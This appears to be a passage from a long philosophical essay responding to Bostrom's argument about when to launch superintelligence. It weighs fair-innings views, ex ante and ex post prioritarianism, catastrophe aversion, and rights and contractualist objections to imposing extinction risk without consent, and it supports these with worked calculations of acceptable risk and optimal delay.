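A sudden breakthrough would change this. Bostrom considers a treatment that arrives some years from now, without superintelligence, and lets people live to 200 or more. If it were 20 years away, most 40-year-olds would live to receive it but most 80-year-olds would not. The 80-year-olds would then be much worse off by total years lived, so giving them priority would favour launching superintelligence earlier.

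### Fair innings and complete lives

Medical ethics has a long tradition of giving the young priority over the old. In *The Value of Life* (1985), the philosopher John Harris set out the fair innings argument. According to this argument, everyone has a claim to reach a reasonable age, such as seventy, and any years after that are a bonus. When doctors cannot save everyone, they should first save people who have not reached that age. Harris also found some force in the opposing view, that anyone who wants to go on living loses something equally precious by dying, whatever their age.

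In *Intergenerational Equity*, the health economist Alan Williams (1997) described the feeling behind the fair innings argument as a sense that someone who dies before completing a normal span of health has been cheated, while someone who lives past it is "living on borrowed time". Williams considered health as well as years, so someone ill since childhood could reach seventy without having had a fair innings. Many poor people could be in the same position.

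Govind Persad, Alan Wertheimer and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a related system, called "complete lives", in *Principles for Allocation of Scarce Medical Interventions* (2009). It combines priority for younger people with other considerations, such as a patient's prognosis and the number of lives doctors can save. People between about 15 and 40 get the highest priority. Infants rank lower because adolescents have already received years of care and education that would be wasted if they died. The system would probably give Bostrom's single dose to the 20-year-old, though not because he has less time left.

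Defenders of these views have a good answer to the charge of ageism. A rule that favours one race or sex harms the same people all their lives, but if a rule favouring the young had always been in force, someone who is now 80 would have had its protection when she was young. Someone who did not know how long they would live might well choose such a rule because it makes an early death less likely, even though it would mean less care in old age.

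The fair innings argument, that people who have not yet had a normal lifespan have the stronger claim, seems even stronger for an early launch than for a scarce drug. When doctors give a drug to an old patient, a young one may go without. An early launch would expose the young to a new danger so that an 80-year-old who had already had a normal life could have a second one.

### How the full cup differs

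Fair innings is a view about who has the stronger claim to extra years, whereas the full cup is about how much those years would benefit the person who gets them. A supporter of fair innings can agree that ten healthy years would greatly benefit an 80-year-old and still think a 20-year-old should have them. On the full cup view, the 80-year-old would not gain much from them.

The two views also respond differently to longer lives. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably grow to match, but the cup would still be full at about seventy. This could turn fair innings into an argument for speed. If a launch were likely to make lives of several centuries normal, the last people to die at 85 might count as having been denied a fair innings. They would have that complaint only if a fair innings is measured by the lifespans of people soon after them, rather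 than by what is normal in their own time.

The full cup would push the launch date back in several ways. Bostrom explains that a successful launch would be worth less because centuries of extra life would add little, although a better quality of life would still matter. The young would get more weight because they might never reach seventy. Their claim would be stronger still because they would lose the most from a failed launch, while the old would lose little.

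How much the young would lose depends on the risk. According to world survival figures from GeoRank, a site that compiles UN data, a 20-year-old has about a 75% chance of reaching seventy. An immediate launch with a 20% risk of killing everyone would raise that chance to about 77%, assuming very low mortality after a success. If the alternative were never launching, a 20-year-old who cared only about reaching seventy should accept a risk of up to about 23%. But they would do far better to wait ten years if the risk fell by a tenth each year, because their chance would then be about 89%.

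Bostrom rejects the full cup as a basic principle. He suspects that people who find a very long life unappealing are thinking of old age as it is now, with its illnesses, pain, loneliness and poor prospects. The objection would lose its force if people regained their health and could share a long future with family and friends. World figures from GeoRank give him some support, since people at 60 can expect about 22 more years but only about 14 in good health. Tsevat's study of elderly patients found that even now, many are reluctant to give up any of their remaining time.

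This is a strong reply to the full-cup argument, but not to the fair-innings argument. More life could be good for old people even if they have a weaker claim to it than people who have lived less.

### Whole lives or present conditions

Total years, fair innings and complete lives all compare people's lives as wholes. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie argued in *Equality and Time* (1989) and later work that these comparisons are incomplete. Suppose residents of a care home are lonely and in pain, while young people next door are comfortable. If the residents were just as comfortable when they were young, and the young will one day be just as miserable, the two groups' whole lives are equally good. McKerlie thought the present difference could still be unjust, and that people who are badly off now can have a claim to help whatever their earlier lives were like.

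Someone who judges who is worse off by comparing whole lives can reply that people often accept bad periods in exchange for better ones. A medical student who works through the night is not treated unjustly if she will have a rewarding career. But this reply is less convincing when the suffering is severe, since few people would refuse pain relief to a dying woman because she had enjoyed her youth.

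If McKerlie is right, a suffering 85-year-old can have priority despite her long life. But her claim is to relief from a bad condition, and it does not obviously extend to centuries of additional life. Good care could also provide some of that relief without a launch. A healthy 85-year-old who is enjoying herself would have no such claim, though she may have just as few years left. Judging people by their present condition therefore supports giving priority to the sick and miserable at any age, rather than to the old as such.

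### Years left in rich and poor countries

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to people with fewer years left also strengthens the case for speed because it favors people in poor countries. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. Poor countries have younger populations, but he says this does not close the gap in average years left.

Malawi and Canada appear to be counterexamples. The United Nations gives the following life expectancies for men and women, using 2018 data for Malawi and 2021 data for Canada.

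| Current age | Years left in Malawi (men, women) | Years left in Canada (men, women) |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 64.0, 69.5 | 79.3, 84.0 |
| 20 | 49.2, 53.5 | 59.9, 64.5 |
| 40 | 33.1, 36.1 | 41.2, 45.2 |
| 60 | 19.0, 20.1 | 23.5, 26.6 |

At any given age, Canadians can expect to live longer than Malawians. But about half of Malawians are under 18, while about half of Canadians are over 40. A 20-year-old in Malawi can expect to have about eight more years left than a 40-year-old in Canada, and Malawians can expect to have more years left than that 40-year-old until they are about 29.

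The same is true of averages across the whole population. Suppose we simplify the real age structures roughly, so that 55% of Malawians are aged 10, 35% are 35 and 10% are 65, while the shares in Canada are 20%, 40% and 40%. The average Malawian would then have about 48 years left to live and the average Canadian about 42.

Nigeria has one of the lowest life expectancies in the world, at 54.9 years, and 44% of its people were under 15 in 2019, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Life Expectancy Ranked Lowest Globally*. A 30-year-old there, who is older than most Nigerians, can expect to live another 37.2 years (GeoRank). In Japan, at the other extreme, the median person's remaining life expectancy was 41.1 years in 2000 and was forecast to fall to 35.0 by 2040 (Sanderson and Scherbov 2005, *Average Remaining Lifetimes Can Increase as Human Populations Age*). If that fall has been steady,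 the figure is now about 37, so most Nigerians probably have more years left than the typical Japanese person.

The same pattern is likely across larger regions. Only 3.8% of Africans are 65 or over, compared with 21.4% of Europeans, according to *All countries*, a table from the French demographic institute INED. Bostrom cites Sanderson and Scherbov to support his claim, but their paper compares only Germany, Japan and the United States. The figures for Malawi and Nigeria assume that death rates stay as they are. If poor countries catch up, as Bostrom expects to some extent, their young people will have even more time left.

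His claim therefore looks wrong for these countries, and perhaps for most comparisons between rich countries and very poor ones. It may still hold within a country, where poor people tend to die sooner than rich people of the same age. People in poor countries are still clearly worse off in total years of life. The 20-year-old in Malawi can expect to live to about 71, and the 40-year-old in Canada to about 83.

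Giving the Malawian extra weight for having a shorter life overall need not bring the launch forward, because he has more years left. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the discount rate is 3%, and life is twice as good after a success, the best delay is 6.9 years for someone with 42 ordinary years left and 7.5 years for someone with 48. If the second person's present life is only half as good, their best delay falls to 5.6 years. Since people in poor countries have more time left on average, their reason to hurry is mainly the hardship of their lives.

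### Illness, poverty and age

Illness, poverty and old age often, but not always, occur together. The table compares four invented people with a healthy 40-year-old Canadian who expects to live to about 83.

| Person | Years lived, left and in total | Worse off by | Preferred launch date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, rich 85-year-old | 85, 7, 92 | Years remaining | Earlier |
| 25-year-old with terminal cancer | 25, 1, 26 | All four measures | Earlier |
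| Healthy 20-year-old in Malawi | 20, 51, 71 | Years lived, total years, full cup | Later, unless present life is poor enough |
| 40-year-old in constant pain, with a normal lifespan | 40, 43, 83 | None | Somewhat earlier |

Only the young cancer patient is worse off by every measure and also has a strong reason to hurry. The argument for an early launch is therefore more secure for people dying young than for the old. But most people close to death are old, so a launch date that gave priority only to people dying young would be based on the interests of a much smaller group.

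None of the four measures counts the person in constant pain as worse off, because they all count years regardless of their quality. Counting healthy years over a whole life would help, and people born in poor countries would still count as worse off. A newborn can expect 73.4 healthy years in Japan but 53.6 in Mali. At 60, the figures are 20.4 and 12.5 (GeoRank), so two people of the same age can expect the illnesses of old age at very different times.

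## Giving priority to the worse off when the outcome is uncertain

Even when a planner who gives priority to the worse off knows who they are, how much risk to accept on their behalf depends on whether the planner judges people by their prospects before a launch or by how their lives turn out. This choice can determine whether the priority favours an earlier or a later launch.

### Equal benefits with unequal weights

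The philosopher Derek Parfit set out prioritarianism, which he called the Priority View, in a 1991 lecture, *Equality or Priority?*. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else is better off. Parfit compared the worse off to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

Economists express this by putting each person's well-being through a function that rises ever more slowly, such as the square root, and adding up the results. If well-being is measured in years of life, raising someone from four years to five adds 0.24 to the total, while raising someone from 60 to 61 adds 0.06. The extra year is equally good for both people, but it counts nearly four times as much when it goes to the first. A hundred dollars also benefits a poor person more than a rich one, but that difference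 belongs in the measure of well-being, before the planner takes the square root.

Bostrom claims that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain, and because the sick and old are less able to wait. He bases this claim on people's prospects before the outcome is known, and does not discuss what happens if the planner judges the results instead.

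### Prospects or results

In *Risk, Death, and Well-Being* (2025), the legal scholar Matthew Adler compares several ways of giving priority to the worse off under uncertainty. In the ex ante version, the planner calculates each person's average well-being across the possible outcomes, takes the square root (or a similar function) of each average, and adds up the results. In the ex post version, the planner takes the square root of each person's well-being in every possible outcome before averaging across outcomes and adding up the results.

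The order of averaging and taking square roots matters. Suppose someone has an even chance of living four more years or 64. The average is 34 years, so on the ex ante version their prospects count the same as a guaranteed 34 years. On the ex post version, they count as the average of the square roots of 4 and 64, which is 5, the same as a guaranteed 25 years. The ex post value is lower because someone who lived only four more years would be very badly off.

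Ex post priority therefore makes a planner more cautious about any gamble with a chance of early death. If the planner counts only remaining years, the square root has the same effect as a curvature of 0.5 in the earlier formula for the diminishing value of extra years. But curvature in that formula described how much people themselves value additional years. Here each year is equally valuable to the person who lives it, and the caution comes entirely from the planner's concern for whoever ends up worst off.

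### One risk, five answers

In a worked example, a 20-year-old has 60 years left and an 80-year-old has five. A launch would either kill both or give each 20 extra years. For simplicity, each lifespan is a fixed number of years.

| Person and measure | No launch | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-year-old, years remaining | 60 | 80 | 0 |
| 80-year-old, years remaining | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| 20-year-old, total years | 80 | 100 | 20 |
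| 80-year-old, total years | 85 | 105 | 80 |

If each considers only their own expected years, the 20-year-old should accept a risk of up to 25% and the 80-year-old up to 80%. A planner choosing for both finds the chance of success, s, at which launching and not launching are equally good. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − s.

| Method | Equation | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 105s = 65 | 38% |
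| Ex ante, years remaining | √(80s) + √(25s) = √60 + √5 | 49% |
| Ex ante, total years | √(20 + 80s) + √(80 + 25s) = √80 + √85 | 37% |
| Ex post, total years | s(√100 + √105) + (1 − s)(√20 + √80) = √80 + √85 | 30% |
| Ex post, years remaining | s(√80 + √25) = √60 + √5 | 28% |

In the second line, the right-hand side is 9.98 and the left-hand side is 13.94 × √s, so √s is 0.716 and s is 0.512. The last line uses the same two numbers, but the chance of success stays outside the square root, so s itself is 0.716 and the acceptable risk falls from 49% to 28%.

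Of the four prioritarian methods, only ex ante priority on remaining years supports taking more risk. It gives extra weight to the 80-year-old, who has little time left and wants to gamble. Ex ante priority on total years lowers the acceptable risk slightly, because the gamble gives the 20-year-old a large chance of a very short life, which makes them the worse off of the two. Ex post priority lowers the acceptable risk on either measure, because a failed launch leaves the 20-year-old with only 20 total years and both people with no remaining years.

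The direction of the effect therefore depends on the version of prioritarianism and the measure of well-being, and it could also depend on the numbers used. A prioritarian who thinks old people are worse off may still want more caution than someone who gives nobody priority.

In a now-or-never choice, the disagreement between the methods matters less when the gain from success is larger. If success gave both people 1,400 more years, the highest acceptable risk would be 97% or 98% under the first three methods, 92% under ex post priority on total years, and 87% under ex post priority on remaining years.

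### The effect on the launch date

Bostrom's claim is about how long to delay, so it needs a separate calculation. Suppose a 40-year-old has an expected 40 years left and an 80-year-old has ten, both at constant mortality rates. The risk from launching is 50% today and falls by a tenth each year, and success gives each person an expected 1,400 years.

| Method | Best delay |
|---|---|
| Ex ante, years remaining | 3.1 years |
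| Ex ante, total years | 3.2 years |
| No priority | 3.4 years |
| Ex post, total years | 3.7 years |
| Ex post, years remaining | 3.9 years |

Ex ante priority shortens the delay, as Bostrom expects, but by no more than about three months. Ex post priority lengthens it by up to six months. The effects are small because both people have a chance of a very long life after the launch. With a delay of about three years, the 40-year-old can expect about 830 more years of life and the 80-year-old about 660, so the 80-year-old is not much worse off.

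Bostrom instead measures disadvantage by how people would fare without superintelligence. On that basis, the 80-year-old has ten years left and the other person has 40, so the square root gives each of the 80-year-old's years twice the weight. If the planner fixes the weights at two to one, the best delay falls to 2.0 years, which is a much stronger form of Bostrom's conclusion.

However, Adler, Hammitt and Treich (2013) object to fixed weights in *The Social Value of Mortality Risk Reduction*. They argue that weighting people by their circumstances before a policy and keeping those weights whatever the policy does violates impartiality. If a policy only swapped two people's circumstances, an impartial planner should consider the result equally good, but fixed weights would generally favour one arrangement. By the same reasoning, an 80-year-old who would live for centuries after a launch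 should not keep the extra weight of someone with ten years left. Bostrom could reply that until the launch succeeds, the person has only ten years left, but the ex ante calculation already includes the possibility of dying before the launch or because of it.

### How priority values wealth, risk and age

Governments face a more ordinary version of this problem when they decide whose risk of death to reduce. Cost-benefit analysis normally values safety by what people would pay for it, which favours the rich. Adler, Hammitt and Treich examined whether other ways of measuring social welfare have the same bias. In their simple one-period model, each person has some wealth and some chance of surviving. They asked how much social welfare rises when one person's chance of survival improves slightly.

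| Method | Does saving a richer person count for more? | Does a person already at high risk get more weight? |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-benefit analysis | Yes | Yes |
| Adding up well-being without priority | Yes | No |
| Ex ante priority | Depends on the strength of priority | Yes |
| Ex post priority | Yes, if wealth has no value after death | No |

Under the ex ante version, a rich person gains more from surviving because their life is better, but a poor person's gain has a higher weight. If wealth has no value after death, these effects cancel out when the planner uses a logarithm, and stronger priority for the worse off favours the poor. The ex post version compares a person's life if they survive with their death. Death leaves rich and poor at the same low level in this model, so saving the richer person is the bigger improvement. Priority for the worse off can therefore favour the rich.

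The result on baseline risk is more directly relevant to Bostrom's argument. A planner who uses the ex ante version gives more weight to a person who will probably die soon, because that person has poor prospects. A planner who uses the ex post version gives no extra weight for this, because that version counts dying early as a disadvantage but not being likely to die.

The single-period model cannot deal with age, because everyone in it has lived equally long. In *Fair innings?*, Adler, Ferranna and colleagues (2021) extended it to whole lives, with separate incomes and survival chances at each age. They proved that, when the measure is lifetime well-being, both versions of prioritarianism give a younger person more weight than an older person with the same incomes and survival chances at every age. This extra weight is in addition to any advantage the young get from having more years to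 gain.

In one of their examples, a planner must choose between treating a 20-year-old and a 70-year-old, each of whom would live ten more years with a drug. If the planner gives no priority to the worse off, the two claims are equal. Suppose instead that the planner uses the ex post version and takes the square root of each person's total years of life, with every year equally good. Treating the 20-year-old then adds √30 − √20, or 1.01, and treating the 70-year-old adds √80 − √70, or 0.58, so the younger patient's ten years count about 1.7 times as much.

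If two people differ only in past income, both versions also give more weight to the one who was poorer, while cost-benefit analysis ignores the difference. In a simulation based on US incomes and survival rates, Adler and colleagues found that a moderate degree of priority favoured the young and made income roughly irrelevant. They think this is close to most people's views about saving lives.

These findings weaken the claim that priority generally favours speed. A lifetime measure gives more weight to the young, who have the most reason to wait. But both studies concern the value of small changes in one person's risk, over ordinary lifespans. A launch would change everyone's risk at once and might lengthen life enormously, so old people who die before it can be worse off over their whole lives than those who live to see it. This is why ex ante priority on total years slightly shortened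 the delay in the timing example, even though it lowered the acceptable risk in the now-or-never example.

### The case for judging prospects

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised a well-known objection to judging only results. Suppose two patients need a drug and there is one dose. A doctor could give it to the first patient or toss a coin. Either way, one patient lives and one dies, so a doctor who looks only at results has no reason to prefer the coin. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives the second patient a fair chance.

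The ex ante version captures this. If the drug gives four years of life, giving it to the first patient is worth √4 + √0, or 2. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected two years, which is worth √2 + √2, or about 2.8. One objection is that the doctor should, by the same reasoning, toss the coin again once it has landed, since giving the winner the drug now leaves the loser with no chance. To avoid tossing forever, the doctor has to take into account that the loser already had a chance.

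A launch would expose everyone to the same probability of death, but the dying could still complain of unfair chances, because a delay would make them less likely than others to live to see the launch. Diamond's objection gives some support to the view that the dying have a claim to a chance as well as to good results, though it does not establish how much danger others should bear to give them that chance.

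The ex ante Pareto principle also supports the ex ante version. It holds that society should prefer a policy that improves everyone's prospects. In a society made up entirely of 20-year-olds like the one in the first example, launching at a 20% risk would raise each person's expected remaining life from 60 years to 64. Ex post priority accepts a risk of at most 13% when applied to remaining years and 19% when applied to total years, so a planner using it would refuse to launch, and everyone would have a reason to complain about a decision made out of concern for the worst off.

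The example assumes that expected years measure each person's interests correctly. If the 20-year-olds disliked risk, a proper measure of their well-being would reflect that, and they might refuse the gamble too. The conflict remains as long as the planner is more cautious than they are.

### The case for judging results

Ex post prioritarians answer that a policy can improve everyone's prospects and still be sure to leave someone badly off. In Adler's example, one policy uses a coin flip to decide which of two people, Lillian and Maya, gets a well-being of 70 and which gets 30, so each has an expected well-being of 50. Under the other policy, both get slightly less than 50 for certain, say 49. The first policy gives both better prospects, so the ex ante Pareto principle requires it. But suppose a prioritarian ranks outcomes by adding up the square roots of people's well-being. The total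 is 13.8 when one person has 70 and the other has 30, and 14 when both have 49, so the prioritarian will think the first policy's result is worse however the coin lands.

The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve built an argument on cases like this in 2013. They hold that people should decide as they know they would with full information. The planner does not know whether Lillian or Maya will get 30, but does know that a fully informed adviser would recommend the equal policy in either case. It would be strange to reject that advice just because the planner does not yet know which of them would lose.

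Adler shows that no form of prioritarianism can satisfy both the ex ante Pareto principle and the requirement to choose a policy when all its possible outcomes are better than all those of the alternative. Giving nobody priority avoids this conflict, and some economists favor it for that reason, but it ignores how well-being is distributed. Adler gives up the ex ante Pareto principle, and accepts that this is probably a minority view among specialists.

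The argument from full information is less helpful for a launch that would save or kill everyone together. A fully informed adviser would recommend launching if the launch was going to succeed and refusing if it was going to fail, but the planner does not know which will happen and so cannot follow that advice. In the society of 20-year-olds, everyone would share the same outcome, so refusing the gamble would not protect an unlucky minority. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's reasoning does apply if the planner knows that a successful launch would leave some people without treatment, even if nobody yet knows who they are.

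### Whether a shared death is less bad

Fleurbaey has proposed another way of combining priority with uncertainty. For each possible outcome, the planner finds the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, then averages those levels. Adler illustrates the method with two people who each have an even chance of a well-being of 25 or 81, using the square root of well-being to give priority to the worse off. If one gets 25 whenever the other gets 81, the equivalent equal level is always 49. If they share the same fate, the level is either 25 or 81, which averages 53, so the method ranks the shared fate higher. The ex ante and ex post versions rank the two arrangements equally, since each person's chances are the same in both.

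With Fleurbaey's method, the acceptable risk in the first worked example is 49% when counting remaining years and 35% when counting total years. In the society of 20-year-olds it is 25%, the same risk each person would accept, so the method does not reject a gamble that benefits everyone equally.

If a failed launch killed everyone, the outcome would be equal in years remaining but not in total years lived, because the 20-year-old's life would be a quarter as long as the 80-year-old's. Without a launch, their lives would be nearly the same length, so a failed launch would create a large inequality in total years lived.

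In his lecture, Parfit also objected to the idea that a disaster could be in one way an improvement because it left everyone equally badly off. By the same reasoning, if a launch would kill half of humanity, killing the other half as well would not help the first half. A defender of the method can reply that it removes the extra penalty for inequality when a gamble would produce no inequality, because the averages depend on how people's fates are linked, but that it does not make any death better.

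This leniency conflicts with the common view that a disaster is especially bad when it kills many people at once. Ralph Keeney, who studied decisions about public risks, made that view precise in 1980. A planner who is averse to catastrophe prefers a higher chance of fewer deaths to a lower chance of more deaths when the expected number of deaths is the same. Such a planner would rather accept 80 million certain deaths than a 1% chance that all eight billion people die.

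Keeney showed that this aversion is incompatible with wanting to equalise people's risks. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe, so there will be exactly one death. If a policy instead gives each an independent 50% chance of dying, their risks become equal, but there is now a one-in-four chance that both die. A launch is an extreme case of this conflict because it exposes everyone to the same risk of death and, if it fails, nobody survives.

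Neither main version of prioritarianism gives extra weight to catastrophes. For a population of otherwise identical people, both versions rate a 1% risk of extinction as exactly as bad as the certain deaths of 80 million people selected by chance. If everyone already knew who the 80 million would be, the ex ante version would favour risking extinction, because that spreads the danger. A planner using Fleurbaey's method would favour risking extinction in both cases. Adler and colleagues report that several government agencies do give extra weight to catastrophes, although surveys suggest that the public does not want them to. These calculations count only people now alive, so they leave out any loss to later generations.

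Adler also objects that Fleurbaey's method can make the choice between two policies depend on people whom neither policy affects, including people who died long ago. The best launch date could then vary with how long ancient Egyptians lived. A fully informed adviser would ignore these unaffected people, so in Adler's view the argument from full information counts against this method as well as the ex ante version.

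He also questions the principle that makes the method attractive, which is that society should take a gamble whenever everyone shares the same fate and the gamble improves everyone's prospects equally. Suppose everyone could have a well-being of 50 for certain, or take a gamble that will almost certainly leave them all at 10 but might raise them all to an enormous level. The principle requires the gamble if the prize is large enough, however small the chance of success. With a 3% chance, the prize has to exceed about 1,343. If these levels are years of life, Bostrom's 1,400 is enough to justify the gamble under this principle, but a planner using ex post priority with a square root would refuse it.

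## Imposing a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it

Unlike surgery, a launch would endanger the people who refused it as much as the people who asked for it. A company or government that went ahead would therefore need to justify imposing the risk on people who object.

### Rights against risk

Giving everyone a right not to be put in danger without their consent would be the simplest way to protect people who object, but hardly any ordinary activity could continue. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) points out that any resident of a town could forbid everyone else to drive there, and the neighbours could forbid that resident to heat a house with coal.

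An obvious solution is to ignore very small risks. Robert Nozick, who raised the problem in 1974, doubted that a believer in rights could say where the limit lies. Stealing a pin violates someone's property rights even though the loss is tiny, so a tiny chance of a serious harm should presumably count too. *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* considers this solution and one that lets people impose risks if they compensate anyone whose rights they infringe. It finds serious practical difficulties with both, and concludes that the problem seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can give a good account of the limit. In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to give one by considering the rights of both the people who impose risks and the people they endanger.

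The risk from a launch would probably exceed any such limit. Hansson reports that most proposals set the limit below which a risk of death is too small to worry about at one in 100,000 or one in a million, and that it is hard to find a proposal above one in 10,000. A 20% risk is 2,000 times as high as one in 10,000. The problem of paralysis shows that it is sometimes acceptable to impose risks on people without their permission, but a risk this large would need a special justification.

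The usual justification for imposing such a risk is that the total benefits exceed the total harms. Hansson's main example against this approach is a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who will have a 90% chance of dying in an explosion just after he fixes the leak, or release the gas, which will give each of 10,000 people nearby a one-in-1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to ten. Hansson thinks a rational manager might still refuse to send the repairman, because doing so would be unfair and infringe his rights.

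Adding up benefits across people also lets one person's gain offset another person's risk. Clinical trials follow a stricter standard, under which the benefits to each participant must outweigh the risks to that participant. In the last section's example, a 20-year-old had 60 years left, an 80-year-old had five, and success would give each of them 20 more. At a 35% risk, a launch would raise their combined expected years from 65 to about 68, so a planner who added up years would go ahead. But it would lower the 20-year-old's own expectation from 60 years to 52, so a committee using the clinical standard would not approve it.

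### A fair exchange of risks

Hansson's compromise, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), is that everyone has a right not to be put at risk, but other people may override it if the risk is part of a fair social system that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger one another, and each gets to drive in return. People can also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone who never drives may accept the danger from cars because they benefit from a factory or a railway that endangers drivers.

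This proposal gives the sick some support, because Hansson allows that a fair system may have to remove or compensate for social inequalities that disease and disability cause. A society that forbade a launch would therefore owe something to the people who were too ill to wait. It might offer them medical research and better care, though this would be poor compensation for someone who could have been cured.

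Launching a superintelligence fits the rest of the proposal badly. Only a few companies and governments could build one, so a farmer in Malawi who bore the risk could not impose a comparable one in return. Exchanges of risk also usually work because they involve many small risks, and most people gain more than they lose over a lifetime. A failed launch would end the exchange for everyone at once.

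Endörfer argues that compensation is likely to be an important part of any compromise that allows highly beneficial but dangerous activities. A launch that killed everyone would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so a developer could compensate people only beforehand, for example by funding their health care or giving them a share of the company. *Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* proposes a more direct rule, that nobody should impose a risk of harm beyond what people could realistically repair. This rule would clearly count against a launch, but it might also count against road traffic, since nobody can repair a death on the road either.

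### Comparing complaints

Contractualists try to settle such conflicts without giving anyone a veto or adding up benefits. In T. M. Scanlon's version, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an action is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it. To decide between two policies, a contractualist compares the strongest complaint that any one person has against each, so weak complaints from many people do not add up to a strong one.

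The answer can depend on whether the manager compares people's complaints before or after the outcome of the gas leak is known. Beforehand, the repairman can object to a 90% chance of death and each neighbour only to a 0.1% chance, so the manager should release the gas. But with 10,000 neighbours exposed, at least one would almost certainly die, and that person would lose as much as the repairman would. If the manager compares complaints afterwards, neither option has a clear advantage, and the number of deaths might reasonably decide between them.

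Johann Frick defended the ex ante approach in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). In one of his cases, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about a thousand would die. The riskier vaccine gives every child better prospects, and Frick thinks this makes it justifiable to each of them. A contractualist who looks only at the results must compare a death with a paralysed leg, and so must choose the first vaccine.

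Suppose a dying person has one year left and a healthy person has 50. A launch today has a 20% risk of killing everyone, a launch in five years has a 10% risk, and success gives anyone still alive another 60 years. The table shows how many years each person can expect.

| Person | Launch today | Launch in five years | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dying | 48 | 1 | 47 years, against waiting |
| Healthy | 48 | 59 | 11 years, against launching today |

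On the ex ante approach, the dying person has by far the stronger complaint. Since contractualists do not add complaints together, one dying person would prevail over any number of healthy people. If the later risk stayed at 10%, the dying person would prevail at any present risk below 50%.

It is hard to believe that the dying should have so much power over everyone else. After a five-year delay, other people will have a year left to live, and they will have the same complaint against waiting any longer. Ex ante contractualism could therefore support a launch long before it was in most people's interests.

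The ex post approach seems to favour the healthy person. If a launch today failed when a later one would have succeeded, that person would lose 65 years, while the dying person would lose at most 59 by waiting. But a rule that gave full weight to every possible loss, however unlikely, would also forbid air travel, because a plane might crash into someone's house. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends ex post contractualism as a viable view, but accepts that it seems to prohibit many valuable activities. A narrower version, which gives full weight only to losses that somebody is certain to suffer, would favour the dying, because some people are certain to die during a delay, while an early launch might kill nobody.

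Other contract theorists ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would choose the highest average well-being, in which case a low enough risk would be acceptable. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. Rawls's rule might not forbid a launch, because some children die soon after birth whether or not one takes place, so the worst position could be equally bad either way. Hansson doubts that people in this imagined situation would all use the same rule, which leaves open what they would agree to.

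### Killing and failing to save

So far, a year lost to heart disease has counted the same as a year lost to a failed launch. But most people think it is worse to kill someone than to fail to save them. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning. She thought they may drive past another person who needs help, but may not run over someone trapped on the road. If a launch is like running someone over, a healthy person could have a stronger complaint against launching than a sick person has against waiting, even with fewer years at stake.

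The distinction makes a large difference to the timing. Suppose a planner counts the loss of someone's future as k times as bad if the launch kills them as it would be if they died of other causes. In the basic timing model, the best delay becomes

t* = (1/r) × ln[k × p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

Each doubling of k adds (ln 2)/r years to any delay that is already above zero, whatever a person's life expectancy. If safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, that is about 6.6 years. The next table assumes a 50% risk today and 1,400 years of life after a success.

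| Weight on deaths from the launch | Best delay, 10 years left | Best delay, 40 years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 2 | 6.9 years | 15.9 years |
| 10 | 22.2 years | 31.2 years |

Counting killing as only twice as bad as letting someone die has a bigger effect than any version of priority in the last section. The 6.9-year delay would be bad for the person with a life expectancy of ten years, who would have about an even chance of surviving it.

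Supporters of an early launch can object that it is meant to help the same people it endangers. Doctors operate on an unconscious patient without consent if surgery offers the best chance of survival, and nobody accuses the surgeon of murder if the patient dies. But doctors rely on what the patient would probably want because they cannot ask. Most people can say whether they want a launch, and some have already said that they don't. Even if they could not be asked, the comparison would fail for anyone whose prospects a launch would worsen, because the surgery is meant to improve the patient's chances.

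A government that stops developers who are ready to launch may also be doing something worse than failing to save people, since preventing a rescue is usually worse than not attempting one. But the police may rightly stop an ambulance from driving through a crowd, even if the patient inside will die. Whether a ban is more like stopping a rescuer or protecting a crowd depends largely on how dangerous the launch is.

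In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) raise a problem for anyone who relies on a strict rule against doing harm. Everyday actions have major long-term effects that nobody can foresee. A drive to the shops slightly alters the traffic, and the changes spread until the driver has caused some deaths and prevented others. If causing a death counts for more than preventing one, the driver should stay at home. They think people who accept such a rule should respond by also accepting a very demanding duty to help others, with a focus on the long term. A less drastic response is to apply the rule only to dangers that people can foresee, which would exclude the effects of most car journeys but still cover extinction caused by launching a risky technology.

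### Who has been asked

Häggström (2025), *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins its case for consent with the example of a taxi driver who is carrying a passenger and two close relatives when a bridge ahead starts to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passenger politely refuses. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release its model GPT-5. He notes that nobody has reliable estimates of the danger from a new model, that eight billion lives are at stake rather than four, and that the driver, unlike Altman, asked first.

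The taxi passengers have almost nothing to gain, which makes their case easier to judge than Bostrom's. If one of them were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the bridge, a 1% risk might be well worth taking for the sick passenger, and the relatives in the taxi might gladly agree to it. The driver should still ask them, since they would be risking their lives too.

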